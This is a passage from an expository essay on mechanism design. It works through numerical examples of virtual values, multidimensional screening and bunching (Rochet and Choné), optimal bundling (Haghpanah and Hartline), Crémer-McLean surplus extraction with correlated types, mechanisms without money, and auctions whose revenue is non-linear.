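The sign changes because a trader who wants to sell is tempted to overstate their value rather than understate it. With uniform values, the virtual value is 2v − 1 for values above m and 2v for values below it. A trader with value 0.4 therefore has a virtual value of −0.2 if m is 0.3, but 0.8 if m is 0.5. *Ironing, Sweeping, and Multidimensional Screening* (Rochet and Choné, 1998) points out that even with one-dimensional types, the designer has to know where participation binds before calculating virtual surplus.

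In this example, no single m works. With m = ½, pointwise maximisation would have the dealer sell to traders with values between ¼ and ½ and buy from those between ½ and ¾, which is the wrong way round. The priced problem would be worth ¼, but the dealer's best plan, selling at ¾ and buying at ¼, earns only 1/8. This plan leaves every trader between ¼ and ¾ with zero, so the price of participation has to be spread over all of them. If Γ(v) is the total price on the participation constraints of types up to v, the virtual value is

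v − (Γ(v) − F(v))/f(v).

In an auction, Γ equals 1 throughout because the participation constraint binds only for the lowest type. Here Γ(v) = 2v − ½ between ¼ and ¾, so every trader in that range has a virtual value of ½. The dealer then loses nothing by not trading with them, and the upper bound on the dealer's expected profit falls to 1/8.

### Many paths through the types

In the dealer's problem, types lie on a line, and the binding truth-telling constraints point from both ends towards the middle. If types have two dimensions, the binding constraints can point in any direction in the plane.

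Rochet and Choné study a monopolist whose products have several qualities. A buyer of type t = (t₁, t₂) who pays p for a product with qualities q₁ and q₂ gets t₁q₁ + t₂q₂ − p. For buyers to report their types honestly, the payoff U(t) must be convex, with a slope of q₁ in the direction of t₁ and q₂ in the direction of t₂. We can find a type's rent by adding up these slopes along any path from a type with zero rent. Every path gives the same rent for a given honest mechanism, but different paths lead to different formulas for the average rent, and so to different virtual values. The useful path is the one along which the truth-telling constraints bind, and that path depends on the mechanism the seller is trying to find.

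A second dimension also makes it worthwhile to turn some buyers away. If a buyer's value for one good is uniform on [1,2], the best price is 1 and everyone buys. Now suppose the seller offers two such goods, with independent values, only as a bundle. Raising the price slightly, from 2 to 2 + ε, brings in ε more from each remaining buyer and loses only the fraction ε²/2 of buyers whose values for both goods are close to 1. The best bundle price is about 2.39, which excludes 7.5% of buyers and raises revenue from 2 to 2.21. Rochet (2024), in *Multidimensional Screening After 37 years*, gives Mark Armstrong's general argument that with m dimensions, a small price rise of ε loses a fraction of buyers of order εᵐ.

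### Bunching with well-behaved distributions

Bunching means that different types get the same product. When types have one dimension and a seller offers different qualities, regularity rules out bunching among the buyers the seller serves. Rochet and Choné show that bunching is typical with several dimensions, even if types are uniformly distributed.

The reason is a conflict between participation and honesty. Take three buyers with types (3, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). The third type is the average of the other two, so its payoff from any product at any price is the average of theirs. If neither of the first two would get a positive payoff from a product, the third wouldn't either. A seller therefore can't serve the middle type while leaving the outer two with nothing.

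Suppose types are uniform on the square from 1 to 2 in each dimension, and producing qualities (q₁, q₂) costs the seller ½(q₁² + q₂²). If we drop the requirement that U be convex, the seller leaves no rent to buyers in a thin region along the two lower edges of the square. That region isn't convex, so no incentive-compatible mechanism can produce it. In Rochet and Choné's solution, the seller excludes buyers in a triangle at the bottom corner, which again contains 7.5% of buyers. Just above the triangle, the seller offers the same product to everyone with the same total t₁ + t₂. For example, all buyers with a total of 2.4 get a quality of 0.05 in each dimension, although their types range from (1, 1.4) to (1.4, 1).

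Rochet and Choné's sweeping procedure tests whether such a bunch is optimal. For each type, we calculate how much profit the seller would lose by leaving that type slightly more rent. Where there is no bunching, this marginal loss is zero for every type that gets some rent. Along the line with a total of 2.4, it adds up to 1.9 at the two ends and −1.9 in between. The seller would therefore like to leave more rent to buyers in the middle and less to those at the ends. But U must be convex, so rent in the middle can't exceed a linear interpolation between the rents at the two ends. The seller does best to make U linear along the line, which means selling everyone on it the same product.

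In general, the positive and negative marginal losses on a bunch must be equal in total size and have the same average type, and the positive ones must be more spread out. These conditions are the same as ironing when there is one dimension, but with several dimensions the seller has to find the shape of each bunch as well as its average.

The problem is hard enough that Rochet and Choné made a mistake in the upper part of their own solution for the square. They thought the best product range was a line of basic products joined to a full square of more varied ones. McCann and Zhang (2023), in *Comment on "Ironing, Sweeping and Multidimensional Screening"*, prove that this solution is inconsistent and indicate how to repair it. Rochet accepts the correction, which Ivar Ekeland and Santiago Moreno had first suggested, and says the true range is shaped like a stingray, with a smooth curve joining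 the line to the square. The general conditions still hold, and buyers with high types still get more variety. Mathematicians are still working out the shape of the regions, as in *Global regularity and free boundary geometry in the planar Choné-Rochet model* (2026).

A few problems have simple solutions without this kind of bunching. In one by Robert Wilson, types are uniform on the quarter of the unit disc in the positive quadrant. The binding constraints run along rays from the origin, and the seller excludes only types within about 0.58 of the origin. But Rochet and Choné show that moving this quarter disc even slightly away from the axes makes bunching optimal. The distribution is still uniform, so no condition like one-dimensional regularity can rule out bunching.

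### Starting from the answer

Haghpanah and Hartline (2014), in *Multi-dimensional Virtual Values and Second-degree Price Discrimination*, avoid searching over all paths by starting from a mechanism they suspect is optimal and working out which paths would prove that it is.

Each type t gets one virtual value per good, written as

φ(t) = t − α(t)/f(t),

where α(t) is an arrow. It points along the path through t, and its length measures the probability of the types further along. With one dimension, α is 1 − F. Any set of paths that accounts for all the probability gives an upper bound on the revenue from every honest mechanism. But for most paths, pointwise maximisation leads to a dishonest mechanism, and the bound is too high.

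Suppose a buyer's values for two goods are uniform on the triangle where each value is at least 1 and their total is at most 3. We suspect the seller should offer only the bundle.

1. If a bundle price is to be optimal whatever it costs to serve a buyer, the virtual values of the two goods must add up to the ordinary virtual value of the total. This is s − (1 − (s − 2)²)/(2(s − 2)), which rises with s and is zero at about 2.215.
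2. This requirement determines the paths. Each path connects buyers who have the same rank among those with the same total, when we order them by their value for one of the goods. In this example, the paths are straight lines from the corner (1, 1).
3. These paths aren't enough on their own. A buyer with values 1.14 and 1.01 gets virtual values of −1.90 and 0.79, so pointwise maximisation would sell this buyer only the good they value less.
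4. The remedy is to sweep along each line of buyers with the same total, dividing the total virtual value between the goods in proportion to the buyer's values. The same buyer now has virtual values of −0.59 and −0.52 and gets neither good.

The last step shifts virtual value towards the good that the buyer prefers. Among buyers with the same total value, incentive compatibility requires that those who like the first good more have at least as good a chance of getting it, relative to the second. The shift therefore can't lower the expected virtual surplus of any incentive-compatible mechanism, so the upper bound still holds. Under a bundle price, each buyer is as likely to get one good as the other, so the shift doesn't change the expected virtual surplus and the bound is exact.

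Pointwise maximisation now gives a mechanism that sells the two goods only as a bundle, at a price of 2.215, and raises about 2.11. No other truthful mechanism raises more revenue, even with lotteries. Selling the goods separately, at a price of 1 each, would raise 2.

Haghpanah and Hartline prove that bundling two goods is optimal for any symmetric distribution in which a buyer's total value for the goods is regular and buyers with higher totals tend to have more unequal values for the two. They also show that a seller who could offer a low-quality version of a product does best to sell only the high-quality version if buyers' value for it is regular and those who value it more tend to value the low-quality version at a higher fraction of that value. If there are several goods but types are one-dimensional, there is only one path. *Bundling Complements* (2026) shows that selling only the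 full bundle is then optimal if every good's virtual value changes from negative to positive at the same type.

The method depends on a good guess. Haghpanah and Hartline acknowledge that pointwise maximisation with linear values and costs gives each buyer a definite outcome unless there is a tie, whereas the best mechanism for several goods may involve lotteries. Rochet describes cases in which the best menu contains infinitely many options. He also cites Sergiu Hart and Philip Reny's result that a seller of several goods may earn less when buyers' values rise, which can't happen with one good.

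### Correlated types and side bets

The truth-telling constraints may also not reduce the seller's revenue at all. Myerson's 1981 paper on auctions gives an example in which two bidders each value an object at 10 or 100. Both values are 10 with probability 1/3, both are 100 with probability 1/3, and each mixed case has probability 1/6. Each bidder therefore assigns probability 2/3 to the other having the same value.

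The seller gives the object to a bidder with the highest reported value, who pays that value. Anyone who reports 10 must also accept a side bet in which they pay 30 if the other bidder reports 100 and receive 15 if the other bidder reports 10.

The bet is worth ⅔·15 − ⅓·30 = 0 on average to a bidder whose value is 10, and ⅓·15 − ⅔·30 = −15 to a bidder whose value is 100. A bidder whose value is 100 could claim a value of 10 and win the object for 10 when the other bidder's value is 10. That happens with probability ⅓, and the lying bidder then wins half the time, so the expected gain from lying is ½·⅓·90 = 15, which the bet exactly cancels. The seller can therefore always sell to the bidder with the highest value and leave neither bidder any rent. Expected revenue is 70, the average of the higher of the two values.

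Because the values are correlated, the seller can serve a bidder with value 10 without leaving rent to anyone. The formula for independent values would still deduct 90 for rent, giving this bidder a virtual value of 10 − 90 = −80, and a seller who followed it would refuse to sell to them.

The multipliers confirm this. Let α be the price on the constraint that a bidder with value 100 shouldn't claim 10, and let K be the total price on the constraints that keep a bidder with value 10 honest and willing to take part. As before, payments must cancel out of the Lagrangian. But the seller can now make a payment depend on the other bidder's report, so this has to hold separately for each report:

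- other bidder reports 10: 1/3 − ⅔K + ⅓α = 0
- other bidder reports 100: 1/6 − ⅓K + ⅔α = 0

The only solution is K = ½ and α = 0. No type jeopardises the bidder with value 10, so that bidder's virtual value is 10. If the values were independent, the two equations would be identical and α could be positive.

Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean proved the general result in the 1980s (described in Kattwinkel, Niemeyer and colleagues, 2026, *Eliciting Information from Opposing Factions*). If money can change hands and no type's beliefs about the other agents are a linear combination of other types' beliefs, a designer can carry out any decision rule without leaving the agents any rent.

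It's doubtful that a real seller could go this far. The weaker the correlation, the larger the bets have to be. If each bidder thought there was a 51% chance that the other had the same value, a bidder who reported 10 would have to risk paying about 562, even though the object is worth at most 100. Bidders would also have to be risk-neutral and have enough money to pay. Myerson also notes that his auction has a second equilibrium, in which both bidders always report 10 and the seller loses 20 every time, although different payments can remove this equilibrium. A seller who never pays bidders can earn at most 66⅔, by keeping the object when both values are 10.

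### Decisions without money

Kattwinkel and colleagues study a designer who cannot use money, and so cannot offer side bets, and who must choose between two options, L and R. One group always wants L and privately knows its quality, ℓ. A rival group always wants R and knows its quality, r. The two qualities are independent and uniform on [0,1]. The designer gets 1 from choosing L if it is the better option, −1 if it is the worse one, and 0 from choosing R.

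Each group would make whichever report gives its option the best chance, so groups report honestly only if that chance is the same for every report. An honest mechanism therefore chooses L equally often at every ℓ and at every r. If we subtract from the designer's payoff a function of ℓ and a function of r that together average zero, these terms cancel out on average, so the expected payoff from every honest mechanism stays the same.

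Kattwinkel and colleagues define the virtual value as the equivalent payoff that minimises what the designer could get by choosing freely with full knowledge of ℓ and r. The functions we subtract act as prices on the honesty constraints. For example, we can subtract λ(ℓ − r) from the designer's payoff:

| Price λ | Priced problem chooses L when ℓ − r is | Value of the priced problem |
|---|---|---|
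| 0 | above 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | above 0 | 0.333 |
| 2 | between 0 and ½, or below −½ | 0.25 |
| 3 | between 0 and ⅓, or below −⅓ | 0.296 |

At λ = 2, each group gets its preferred option half the time whatever it reports, so neither gains by misreporting and the plan is therefore optimal. The designer sides with the group that makes the stronger case, unless the gap exceeds one half, in which case the designer sides with the weaker. The designer chooses the better option 75% of the time and gets half the benefit of full information. The designer has to commit to the plan because it sometimes requires choosing an option that is clearly worse.

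If the designer instead gained ℓ − r from choosing L, we could subtract the whole payoff, leaving zero, so consulting the groups would be worthless. More generally, the designer can benefit only from the part of the payoff that isn't a sum of separate terms for each group. The counterpart of regularity is the condition that the payoff almost nowhere equals any such sum. This rules out ties, so pointwise maximisation gives the optimal mechanism directly. Without this condition, the designer may need a carefully chosen tie-breaking rule.

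Correlation between signals let Myerson's seller extract all the surplus, but it hurts a designer who cannot use money. Suppose each group has one of two signals, and the designer chooses L when the reports match. If the signals are independent and equally likely, neither group can gain by lying. If a group's own signal tells it something about the other's, it can choose the report more likely to produce the outcome it wants, and the designer cannot offset this gain with a bet on the other group's report. Under the same condition on beliefs that removes all rents when there is money, the only mechanisms without money in which honest reporting is optimal are those that ignore the reports.

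### Revenue that isn't linear in the chance of winning

Apart from Rochet and Choné's convex quality costs, the designer's objective in all these cases is still linear in the outcome probabilities. In *Reduced Forms*, Andreyanov, Krasikov and Suzdaltsev (2026) study auctions in which the revenue from a bidder is non-linear in that bidder's chance of winning.

This happens, for example, when bidders can invest before the auction. Suppose an investment of z costs z²/2 and makes the object worth z more to the bidder. A bidder who wins with probability x will invest x, which adds x²/2 to their expected payoff. The seller's revenue from a bidder with value v is x·φ(v) + x²/2, where φ(v) is the ordinary virtual value. Its derivative in x is φ(v) + x, so the seller gains more from raising a bidder's probability of winning when that probability is already high.

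That is why maximising type by type fails. A bidder's chance of winning is an average over all the values that the others might have, so the seller can't decide who should win for one set of values without knowing who wins for the rest. Suppose two bidders are both known to have a value of 1. If each wins half the time, each invests ½, and the seller can collect 1.25 in total. If one always wins, that bidder invests 1, the other invests nothing, and the seller can collect 1.5. A seller who looked only at a single auction would have no reason to favour either bidder, because the two are identical.

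The seller must instead choose the winning probabilities together, and they must be consistent with having only one object. For example, two bidders can't both have an 80% chance of winning when their values are above the median. The object would then go to a bidder with an above-median value 80% of the time, but at least one bidder has such a value only 75% of the time. If the bidders' values have different distributions, an inequality of this kind must hold for every combination of cutoffs. Andreyanov and colleagues prove that it is enough to check the inequality along a single curve, which they call the principal curve.

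They then solve for the optimal auction in cases that don't need ironing. The seller ranks bidders by "principal virtual values", which equalise the bidders' marginal revenues along this curve and include the shadow cost of taking winning probability away from another bidder. If revenue is linear, marginal revenue doesn't depend on the chance of winning, and the principal virtual values are the same as Myerson's virtual values.

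Whether the optimal auction favours a bidder can also depend on their type. In an application with one group of risk-neutral bidders and one of risk-averse bidders, it favours the risk-averse at low types and the risk-neutral at high types. Risk-averse bidders will pay extra to be almost certain of winning, so they are the stronger group when winning probabilities are high and the weaker one when they are low. At low types, the seller may also give the highest-ranked bidder only some chance of winning, because a higher chance would reduce revenue.

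### Losing the formula and losing the prices

Duality still applies in most of these departures, although the closed formula is lost. With finitely many types and outcomes, the problems with a middle type, correlated types or no money are still linear programmes, so the best multipliers exist but can be hard to find. The same is true of selling several goods. For that problem, Haghpanah and Hartline cite a strong duality theorem by Constantinos Daskalakis and colleagues that also covers continuous values. Non-linear revenue needn't be an obstacle either, because the problem is still convex if revenue is concave in the winning probabilities.

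Investment before the auction is different, because revenue is then convex in the chance of winning. Return to the two bidders with a value of 1, and suppose that the object is available only half the time and that they must invest before finding out whether it is. The best plan promises it to one bidder whenever it is available, which is worth ½ + ⅛ = 0.625. If winning probability has a price λ, a bidder who wins with probability x contributes (1 − λ)·x + x²/2 to the priced problem. This is always highest at x = 0 or x = 1, and never at the ½ that the best plan requires. The lowest bound that any price gives is 0.75, at λ = 1.5, which is still above 0.625. For convex revenue, Andreyanov and colleagues instead search among the extreme points of the feasible set, which are the plans that aren't mixtures of other feasible plans.
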